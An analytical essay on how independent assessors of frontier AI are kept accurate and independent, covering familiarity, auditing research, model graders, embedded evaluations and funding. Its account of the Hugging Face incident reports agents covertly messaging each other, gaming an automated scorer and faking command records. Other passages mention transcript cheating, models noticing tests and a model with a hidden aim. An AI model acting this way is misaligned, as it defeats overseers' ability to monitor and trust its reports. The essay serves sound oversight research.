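A fairer comparison would choose developers and models regardless of how well they had behaved, and would include some models whose danger is uncertain enough for reasonable people to disagree. Insiders and outsiders would work from the same evidence and record their ratings before seeing each other's drafts.

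## Whether knowing the system well makes an assessor more accurate or more lenient

Outsiders usually know an AI system less well than the developer's staff do, and developers have begun to bring some of them inside so they can catch up. Whether this improves their judgement depends on what they learn. An assessor who has studied the developer's manuals knows which settings make a model perform best, but may never have watched people use it. A pharmacist who has checked a model's advice every day for a year knows how it usually behaves, but perhaps nothing about how it works. An assessor who socialises with the engineers may learn little about the model and still find it awkward to call their work dangerous.

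"Familiarity" can mean technical knowledge, time spent observing or a relationship with the makers. These often occur together, so it is hard to tell which one changed an assessor's mind. Leniency also differs from inaccuracy in general, because a lenient assessor rates a system as safer than the evidence justifies, while an ignorant one can err in either direction.

### Knowing how to run the model

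In September 2026, the non-profit ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model's best score was 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

In the standard harness, Astra had to choose which notes to carry forward, and it lost the rest of its reasoning. The other harness, the provider adapter, kept the model's hidden reasoning and used compaction, which condenses a long session so the model can continue it.

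| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the standard harness with maximum effort. The 62.7% from the standard harness measures how Astra compares with other developers' models on the same minimal interface, while the 99.9% from the adapter measures how well it plays with the memory features its developer designed for it. People confused the two almost immediately. A widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW had published the same comparison, as it acknowledges in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

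OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's engineers found out why Sol scored so badly by reading the model's attempts. The harness was discarding Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropping the oldest moves once the record grew long. With OpenAI's usual settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens. An outsider could have found the same faults, but the engineers had an advantage because they knew how OpenAI trains its models and runs them for customers.

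They also had a good reason to look, since a low score on a famous test was embarrassing. The company would have welcomed a low score on a test of weapons expertise, because it could then release the model with fewer safeguards. The developer therefore has the least incentive to use its technical knowledge fully in the tests where underestimating a model is most dangerous. That is a strong reason to give outsiders this knowledge. OpenAI shares advice on elicitation with them and asks them to run at least a baseline test through Codex, its coding agent.

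Technical knowledge doesn't consistently raise or lower ratings. A larger token budget made the model in AISI's cyber exercise look more dangerous, whereas METR roughly halved its estimate of how long a task GPT-5.4 could handle after finding cheating in the transcripts.

An assessor also has to know what a test is for. OpenAI recommends using the strongest credible harness to judge what a model can do, but fixed tasks, scoring and budgets to compare models. A test of safeguards should match the skill and resources of the attacker it simulates. AISI's testers used Codex to build a harness that kept their jailbreak working through long tasks, as a skilled attacker might. Using the same resources to simulate an amateur would exaggerate the risk. OpenAI's advice leaves open how to test for misaligned behaviour, where a better harness may change what the model tries to do as well as what it can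 do.

### Time spent watching

In 1990, the psychologist Hannah Rothstein analysed ratings of nearly 10,000 employees, each rated by two supervisors. The longer the supervisors had known the employee, the more closely their ratings agreed, but the correlation levelled off at around 0.6, where 1 would be perfect agreement. So even supervisors with plenty of time to observe the same person rated them rather differently.

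Two supervisors can agree because they share a prejudice, so agreement doesn't establish accuracy. A 2006 experiment by Letzring, Wells and Funder comes closer to measuring accuracy. They put strangers in groups of three and varied what the groups did and how long they spent together, up to about three hours. Participants with more information judged one another's personalities more accurately, measured against a combination of self-descriptions, the views of people who knew them and an interviewer's assessment. But the participants had no professional stake in their judgments and little time to develop loyalty to one another.

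These results only partly apply to AI. An assessor can run thousands of copies of a model in an afternoon, so gathering a large sample of its behaviour doesn't take months. Time matters more for observing change. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) cites research on a training run of OpenAI's o3 in which the share of cases where the model wrote that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. A model might also learn during training to stop writing this, and an assessor who saw only the finished model would then miss a warning that had been visible earlier.

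Repeated visits can also make inspectors less critical. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) examined nearly 17,000 inspections of factories that supply international brands and found that inspectors reported fewer violations at factories they had visited before. Some factories may have improved between visits, although the researchers tried to adjust for this. The study also can't show whether returning inspectors had grown friendly with the managers or had stopped looking as hard, and these problems need different remedies.

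### Knowing the people

Supervisors tend to give higher ratings to employees they like. Sutton, Baldwin and colleagues pooled studies of job appraisals in 2013 and estimated a correlation of about 0.77 between liking and ratings. This could be favouritism, but supervisors may also like employees because they do good work.

An earlier study of telephone company employees (Duarte, Goodson and Klich, 1993) helps to separate these explanations because it included objective performance records. Employees who had a close working relationship with their supervisor received high ratings whatever their records showed, while other employees' ratings reflected their records. This is much better evidence of leniency, although the relationships were not randomly assigned.

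A supervisor has to keep working with the person being rated, whereas an outside assessor can leave. But METR's staff keep returning to the same few developers, and some may know people there from university or past jobs. Even so, METR was more critical than usual after it got deeper access. Its November 2026 review came out three weeks after Anthropic announced that METR's team was working inside the company, and it found that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. A single case over a short stay can't rule out leniency, but it shows that an assessor with friendly access can still reach an unwelcome finding.

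### What happens when auditors stay for years

Financial auditors often serve the same client for years, so their knowledge of the client and their relationships with its staff grow together. Research on auditors doesn't support a simple rule that longer tenure makes audits worse.

Auditors seem to do worse work in their first few years with a client. In 2002, Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds compared US companies by how long they had used the same audit firm. They judged the quality of the accounts largely by accounting adjustments that the company's activities didn't explain. Quality was lower in the first two or three years than in years four to eight, and they found no decline at nine years or more. Carcello and Nagy reported in 2004 that fraudulent accounts were also more common in an audit firm's first three years with a client, and they found no increase in fraud when the firm had stayed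 for a long time.

These studies measured how long the audit firm had served the client. Carey and Simnett (2006) instead studied the individual partner in charge of each audit in Australia. Partners who had served a client for more than seven years were less likely to warn that a troubled company might fail, which looks like leniency. But unexplained adjustments in their clients' accounts were no larger, and in Taiwan, Chen, Lin and Lin (2008) found that such adjustments shrank as partners stayed longer.

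Bell, Causholli and Knechel (2015) measured audit quality unusually directly, using a large audit firm's internal inspections of its own work. Quality was lower in first-year audits, then rose, and fell again when the relationship became very long. The late decline came entirely from private clients, while audits of companies registered with the US securities regulator were best after very long relationships. Investors and regulators scrutinise those companies more closely, which may stop long-serving auditors from becoming lenient. If so, publishing an AI assessor's findings could matter more than limiting how long the assessor stays.

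Companies also choose when to change auditors, and one with something to hide may dismiss an auditor who asks awkward questions. Short tenure could then be a result of bad accounts rather than their cause. This is less of a problem when rules force a change. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) studied compulsory rotation of audit partners in China by comparing companies' accounts before and after the audit. Auditors made more corrections in the departing partner's last year and in the successor's first. The successor looked at the accounts afresh, and the departing partner may have been more careful because someone else would soon read the files.

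Changing the whole audit firm appears to reduce quality more than changing only the partner. In Italy, where the law required companies to change firms, Cameran and colleagues reported in 2015 that the quality of accounts was lower in the first three years after a change than in later years. A new partner inherits colleagues and files that a new firm doesn't have.

For AI, this favours changing the individuals who assess a developer while keeping the organisation they work for, though the time limits used in auditing don't carry over. An auditor applies nearly the same accounting standards to each new client, but an AI assessor has to learn each developer's software from scratch, so assessments in the first months or years are probably even weaker than in auditing. AI companies also replace their models so often that a long-serving assessor's knowledge goes out of date sooner than an auditor's.

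### When the assessor is also a model

Assessors increasingly use AI models to read transcripts and grade answers. METR and Redwood Research relied on them when investigating the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI, because they had six days on site and far more material than they could read. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes investigator Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote that the AI agents' analyses were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

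Language models used as assessors can favour familiar text even though they have no careers or friendships to protect. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that language models tended to score their own writing above other models' writing even when human judges saw no difference in quality. The better a model was at recognising its own text, the more strongly it preferred that text. Later that year, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri suggested another explanation, that models favour their own text because it is the most familiar to them. They found that models gave higher marks than people did to text that was predictable to the models, whoever had written it.

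Results from 2025 suggest that the bias also extends to related models. Spiliopoulou and colleagues compared model graders' marks with human ones and found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers and those of other models from the same developer. Goel and colleagues found that graders favoured models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after accounting for those models' capability. Using a rival developer's model as the grader may therefore reduce the bias less than expected if the developers have trained their models in similar ways.

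Some of this preference may be deserved. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used mathematics, factual knowledge and programming problems with checkable answers. Stronger models preferred their own answers largely because those answers were right more often, but when a strong model was wrong, it was especially likely to prefer its own answer anyway. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) raises a further doubt about the earlier studies. A model that can't solve a problem is also bad at judging other models' solutions to it, so it may pick its own wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is right. After the researchers adjusted for this, only about half of the apparent cases of self-preference remained statistically significant.

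All these experiments concern the quality of answers, so the bias they found may be weaker, stronger or absent when a model searches for break-ins, as Claude did when Anthropic had it review millions of Claude transcripts. But the stakes are higher in that kind of search. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment in Hacker-Opus, an experimental Anthropic model that chased rewards and readily joined a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. That failure may have had nothing to do with favouritism, but it is a reason to have people check a sample of what a model grader passes as well as what it flags.

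### Bringing assessors inside

Embedded assessment is meant to give outsiders an insider's knowledge without making them dependent on the developer. In work led by the research organisation GovAI, Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessors to have access comparable to that of the developer's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers. The assessors would work in the developer's offices, use its internal systems and interview its staff.

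During METR's three-week stay at Anthropic in March 2026, inside knowledge revealed weaknesses that outsiders would probably have missed. Assessors on site can also compare what managers tell them with what they see, and ask for more when something doesn't fit. At OpenAI, METR and Redwood asked how the company had put together the data it gave them and requested a fuller set of transcripts. But they couldn't query the model involved in the attack or examine the relevant infrastructure data directly, so being on site did not by itself give them an employee's knowledge.

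On 12 September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised evaluators access like an employee's. Anthropic has come closer to providing it. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues working on alignment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. It also says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess.

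Even with more access, METR was unsure what some of the evidence meant. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain. Outsiders can't easily judge whether familiarity affected how METR resolved these doubts, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

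OpenAI's arrangements, announced on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, are narrower. Besides Apollo Research's four-month study, there are three other projects:

- Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, has six weeks to examine how well the company's alignment tests work, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which the model learns from rewards.
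- Goodfire, which develops tools for examining models' internals, will monitor and debug training.

Critics point out that the assessors don't work as employees do. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the groups seem able to talk to employees. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone it hasn't approved. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the projects but objected that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

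Assessors who are given an approved list of contacts will get to know the people OpenAI has chosen, and could become friendly with them, while perhaps learning less from colleagues who might disagree. Goodfire's role raises a different problem, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve the models. This work is useful, but an assessor who helps to repair a system may later have to judge the repair. Financial auditors have rules against reviewing their own work.

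Anthropic has its own difficulties with independence. Its first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm that already ran a joint business group with the company, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded assessors should have no other significant business with the developer. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic also keeps a right to approve reports by evaluators it hasn't worked with before, while they establish a working relationship. The company reasons that newcomers need time to learn how its models work and are likely to make mistakes early on. But new assessors then gain their freedom to publish by getting on with the company, which could make them cautious before they have written anything.

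### Staying, rotating and leaving

Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded assessors stay continuously and publish detailed reports at least quarterly. Developers change their models, tools and permissions so often that a visiting assessor's findings can soon be out of date, and an assessor who stays can check whether a fix still works. Assessors who already know the systems could also start investigating an accident sooner.

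Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in large banks, but such inspectors can become lenient. After the 2008 financial crisis, the New York branch of the US central bank asked David Beim, a professor of finance, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. His 2009 report described examiners who deferred to the banks and were slow to challenge them. One person he interviewed had seen this happen within three weeks of starting the job. Unlike those examiners, METR has no legal powers and depends on the company it assesses for access. It may still be more willing to criticise, because its reputation depends on its published findings, while bank examiners mostly work in secret.

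US bank regulators try to keep examiners from growing too close to the banks they supervise by moving the examiner in charge of a large bank after about five years. An organisation that assesses AI systems could rotate people much sooner and have each newcomer overlap with the person leaving, so that the team keeps its technical knowledge. It could also have embedded staff collect the evidence while colleagues who have never met the developer's employees decide on the rating. Those colleagues would lose some context and have to rely on what the embedded staff chose to pass on, but they would not have to keep working alongside the engineers whose system they had rated.

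Cooling-off periods address an assessor's hope of a job with the developer. For a year after leaving their agency, some senior US bank examiners can't accept paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues cite this rule, but mainly propose cooling-off periods before an assessor joins one of the developer's competitors. That would protect the developer's secrets but do little to keep the assessor impartial, because someone embedded at Anthropic who hopes to work there would still have a reason to be agreeable. Assessors also need a cooling-off period before joining the developer they assessed. OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest.

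Some efforts to protect secrets could make assessors less accurate. Reuters reports that one measure under discussion would stop people embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would reduce the risk of leaks, but it would also stop assessors from comparing the two companies' practices directly, and few people are qualified to do the work.

### An experiment with planted faults

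Nobody has yet measured how each kind of familiarity affects AI assessors, but an experiment could do it. In the closest one so far, published in 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the aim, while the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not. This suggests that technical access helps, but one unsuccessful team is very little evidence, and the experiment didn't test the effects of time or relationships.

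A better version would give every assessor the same set of systems and documents. Some would contain planted faults, such as a monitor that skips certain activity, a model trained to hide an ability or a safety report that leaves out a bad result, and others would be sound. The organisers would assign three things at random and independently of one another: whether assessors receive technical training on the system, whether they have two days or two weeks to observe it, and whether they work alongside its makers or never meet them. The makers shouldn't know where the faults are, because they might give them away in conversation.

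The sound systems are essential because they make it possible to separate accuracy from leniency. Suppose that assessors flag a share *H* of the faulty systems and a share *F* of the sound ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study such judgements, combines these into two measures:

- Sensitivity, *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), is how well assessors can tell faulty systems from sound ones.
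- The criterion, *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)], is how reluctant they are to report a fault.

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. In a hypothetical example, assessors who never meet the makers flag 60% of faulty systems and 20% of sound ones, while those who work alongside the makers flag 45% and 11%. Both groups have a sensitivity of about 1.1, so they are equally good at telling faulty systems from sound ones. But the criterion rises from about 0.3 to 0.7, so contact has made assessors more reluctant to report a fault. Training that raised sensitivity and left the criterion unchanged would make assessors more accurate without making them more lenient.

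To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 60% to 45%, each group of assessors would need to make about 170 judgements of faulty systems. If every assessor examined ten, each group would need at least 17 assessors, and more in practice because judgements by the same person tend to be similar. The organisers could just about recruit that many from the field, especially if they also included security engineers and graduate students.

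The organisers would find it hardest to reproduce a relationship that matters to the assessor. Two weeks of pleasant meetings are a poor substitute for years of contact with a company that might offer the assessor a job or withdraw access. The organisers could get closer by telling a random half of the assessors that the makers will decide whether to invite them back for further paid work, and then letting the makers decide.

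## Who appoints, pays and can silence an outside assessor

An outside assessor can still depend on the developer. The developer may choose the assessor, pay the fee or supply the computing power, decide which questions the assessor can examine, cut passages from the report and decide whether to invite the same people again. A regulator or a common fund could take over some of these roles. The best evidence on whether that would change what assessors report comes from factories in western India, where researchers could compare auditors' figures with the pollution the plants actually emitted.

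### Factories that could no longer pick their auditors

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to send the state regulator a yearly audit. An auditor visits three times a year and measures the pollution in the plant's waste water and chimney gases. The plant chooses the auditor and pays the fee. As safeguards, the rules required audit teams to requalify every two years, barred firms from auditing a plant for more than three years running, and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports. Yet plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480), while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were presumably skipping some of the measurements.

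Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
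- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover an honest audit and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to measure a random 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's figures matched the re-checks. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

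The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Towards the end, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of these plants, without warning the auditors or telling the regulator the results.

Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They favoured figures just below the limit, which look less suspicious than very low ones. For airborne particles, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. Of the re-checks, 19% fell in that range and 59% were over the limit.

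The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but didn't end them, since 39% of the auditors' particle readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the re-checks. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more pollution at the plants that hadn't chosen them. So the improvement didn't come merely from attracting more honest firms, nor did it come from giving firms more money to spend on their work, because that would have helped at both kinds of plant.

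About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured the pollution itself. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants under the new rules. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and almost all of it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because honest reports changed what factories did mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

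The experiment shows that the reforms worked as a package, but not how much each one contributed. The sample was too small to test random assignment, central pay and re-checks separately, so the plants got all three together. The accuracy bonus started a year later, and reported pollution then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, which suggests that the bonus helped. But no comparable group had the other reforms without the bonus, so something else might have caused the jump. Weaker evidence suggests that re-checks helped too. At plants under the old rules, auditors reported more accurately if one of their clients had recently had a re-check.

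Duflo and colleagues expect the parts of the package to work badly alone. Without checks, auditors could pocket higher pay without reporting more accurately. Re-checks do less good if a reputation for leniency still wins clients, and random assignment won't help if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring anything. The researchers estimate that the whole package costs around $1,300 per plant and brings benefits of $7,300, though they call these numbers far from definitive. They also followed the plants for only two years, and the people doing the re-checks might eventually collude with the auditors.

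AI assessment differs from the Gujarat audits in important ways. Anyone with the right equipment can measure a factory's waste water again to check an auditor's reading. Nobody can check a "very low" risk of catastrophe that way, though a second team could repeat a random sample of an assessor's tests or read some of the same transcripts. Gujarat also had more than 30 audit firms to assign, and a new auditor didn't need months to understand a plant. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in fields where auditors must first learn a client's affairs, and AI is plainly one of them. Finally, a Gujarat factory risked closure if it filed no audit, whereas an AI developer can often turn down an assessor whose terms it dislikes.

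### Fees, credits and a place in the queue

The simplest way to remove the pressure of fees is to refuse them, as METR does. It doesn't take money from AI companies' employees either, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. It relies on donations instead, including about $17 million committed in 2024 through the Audacious Project, which brings philanthropists together to fund large projects.

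But METR still needs access that only developers can give. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports of model evaluations since 2023. METR did 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The other three had no company involvement, and all covered publicly downloadable models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. METR can't evaluate a leading American model before its public release unless the developer invites it to.

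Free computing power creates a similar dependence. According to NPR, METR has acknowledged that its access to unreleased models and its free use of companies' products incentivize "a cordial relationship with AI companies". Free computing credits determine how much work METR can do, even though they don't make its staff richer, and a developer could stop supplying them without disputing any of METR's findings.

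Some ties between assessors and developers are personal. METR works in a shared research centre, Constellation, that also hosts staff from AI companies, and it has disclosed that people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with company employees. It now has a conflict-of-interest policy under which it weighs possible bias against the skills a project needs. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with those they assess. The field has only a few dozen organisations, so this is hard to avoid. Assessors who used to work for a developer may also own shares that they can't yet sell, which gives them a financial stake in the company.

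Commercial assessors depend on developers for money as well as cooperation, and some also sell them other services. NPR found that when Anthropic chose Accenture, an existing business partner, as an embedded evaluator, neither company's press release mentioned the possible conflict of interest. In a precedent from accountancy, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions of dollars for consulting while Andersen was supposed to be checking its accounts. Enron's collapse in 2001 wiped out thousands of jobs and pensions.

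Fees can bias an assessor without any fraud. Duflo and colleagues cite research that compared two credit rating agencies' opinions of the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake. An AI evaluator that gets half its revenue from one developer may likewise settle doubtful cases in that developer's favour without writing anything false.

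A developer can also weaken an assessment by allowing too little time for it. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed to examine OpenAI's Astra in five business days before its release. SecureBio narrowed its work to fit that schedule, then got only four days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outsiders often get just 10 to 14 days' notice of a release.

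The public knows about SecureBio's lost day because of AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for outside evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. Several evaluators have adopted the standard voluntarily, and they answer questions about the conditions they worked under and any conflicts of interest. Readers can therefore compare SecureBio's four business days with AEF-1's advice that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the forum, still calls transparency in the field "quite poor overall".

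Disclosure helps readers decide how much to trust a result, but it doesn't get the assessor more time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only legal mandates would change this. Expert assessors are scarce, but they have little power over developers because a developer can usually release its model without any particular evaluator's report. An assessor who insisted on 20 days might therefore be given no time at all.

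### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the attack on Hugging Face shows how these pressures can combine when neither side acts in obvious bad faith. OpenAI agreed on 29 July 2026 to let outsiders examine how its agents had behaved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, working under contract to METR, spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits, as they disclose in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

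Their findings were embarrassing for OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated through a shared store of software packages, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the automated scorer for their hacking test worked so that they could trick it. About 7% of the transcripts also contained faked records of the commands the agents had run, though the fakes the investigators found were small experiments.

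OpenAI and the investigators agreed in advance on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, and whether they cooperated or hid their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test's design had contributed to the agents' behaviour. This was useful to ask, but the answer was likely to put some of the blame on the test. The investigators found that the design had contributed, because perhaps 30–40% of the target programs were impossible to break into in the intended way, which led the agents to look for ways to cheat.

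The agreement left out other questions that readers might care about more. The investigators were not to judge whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion had spread, or whether the company's own inquiry and repairs were adequate. They also couldn't ask how training had produced the behaviour or whether it was part of a wider pattern. The review period ended on 13 July, although agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after that.

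OpenAI could also cut any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. It removed some context about how the main model had been trained and used. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' private reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the confidential version, so the investigators paraphrased others. They tried to agree with OpenAI on wording that told readers where cuts had been made. On the first page, they state that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

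OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the investigators made corrections and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone. In a footnote, they acknowledge that METR's work relies on good relationships with companies and that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They admit that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims.

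Critics objected that no other industry would call such a report independent. OpenAI chose the investigators, helped set the questions, could edit the report and could choose not to invite the same people back. Mother Jones had made a similar complaint in its headline. Some wanted something closer to the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes. Manufacturers provide experts for its inquiries, but the board decides what to examine and writes the conclusions. The critics mostly blamed OpenAI's terms rather than the three investigators, and several critics praised the investigators' work.

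Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, calls OpenAI's cooperation "an excellent precedent" in his summary for Redwood, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out gaps in the data in their drafts, and OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts from a much broader search, aimed at every agent that had used the main message board. An assessor therefore has some power too, because a company that wants credit for openness won't want the assessor to report that its data was incomplete.

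The limits on the investigation's scope probably did more damage than the redactions. The report was damning enough to show that OpenAI hadn't used its veto to remove all serious criticism, and most of the cuts were visible. But judging whether the safeguards were adequate wasn't the investigators' job, so readers couldn't learn that from the report, however candid it was. OpenAI answered such questions itself, in a separate report that METR and Redwood didn't see before publication. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explains that the company also engaged advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its key findings and suggest improvements. Such advisers may be excellent, but they are helping the client with its own account of what went wrong.

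### The three dismissals

An outside assessor also depends on employees who are willing to talk. METR and Redwood spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers during their six days. About two months later, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. The dispute became public in October 2026.

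Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. He said a manager told him he was being fired because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). "[T]alking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing its ability to monitor what its agents were thinking.

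Balesni similarly wrote that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denies. Wang warned that anyone still at OpenAI who worked closely with outsiders could be dismissed next. In an open letter, the three urged the company to keep working with outside researchers and said their dismissals had frightened former colleagues.

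OpenAI gives a different account. Its research leaders stated on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and "a significant breach of trust" beyond anything in the letter. They denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and declined to give details because they generally keep employment matters private (the full statement is in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, people familiar with the matter had earlier told the Wall Street Journal that the company accused the three of giving confidential information to an outside safety organisation. OpenAI later indicated that the misconduct went further.

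Neither side has published evidence that would settle the matter. A company must be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets, and outside assessors would soon lose their access if their contacts ignored the rules. But if Korbak is right that nobody told him what he had done wrong, other employees can't tell what is forbidden. Cautious employees will answer an assessor's questions as briefly as possible or refer the questions to a manager. That could make an assessment worse even if the company redacts nothing, and the assessor might never know it had happened.

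All three feared that OpenAI would use the affair to pull back from METR. On 9 October the company replied that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would announce them within weeks. On 16 November it announced four groups, including METR. Some of the new assessors have only limited contact with staff, which makes the employees who may speak to them more important.

### A fund to pay the assessors

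Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that the leading companies pay into a common fund, which would select and pay assessors so that developers have no say in the choice. A company might contribute 0.05% of what it invests in developing general-purpose AI. At mid-2025 investment levels, that would be roughly $10 million to $50 million from each of the biggest developers, in the same range as the fees large American companies pay their financial auditors.

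An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would decide who qualified as an assessor, rotate assessors who worked with only one company, and give them a protected channel for reporting interference. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum provide the initial funding. This is practical because its members have the money, but whoever sets up the fund will also influence who runs it, and the Forum represents the companies that the assessors would evaluate.

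The plan resembles the first two parts of the Gujarat package, in which a third party assigns the auditor and a central pool pays, but it has no random re-checks or bonus for accuracy. Because the experiment tested all the parts together, it can't show whether this kind of fund would make AI assessors more candid by itself. Duflo and colleagues would expect a fund alone to do less than the full package. The fund could add re-checks cheaply by hiring a second team to repeat a random fifth of the tests in each assessment.

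A fund would most help commercial assessors, who would no longer have to please a developer to get paid, and small groups that can't raise donations. It would help METR less, because METR already refuses fees. METR depends on developers for access, and a developer that had paid into the fund could still give the fund's assessors only four days, a narrow list of questions and a contract that gives the developer the right to redact. To change that, companies would have to commit in advance to standard terms, or a government would have to impose them.

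### What laws and accords require

So far, governments have mostly required developers to assess their own models and publish something about it. In Europe, the AI Act makes developers of the most powerful general-purpose models evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The Act doesn't oblige these developers to use outside evaluators, and NPR describes outside evaluation under it as a recommendation. Koivula and Tlaie write that the EU's Code of Practice requires outside evaluation in certain cases, but the code is voluntary, so this applies only to developers that sign it as a way of showing that they comply with the Act.

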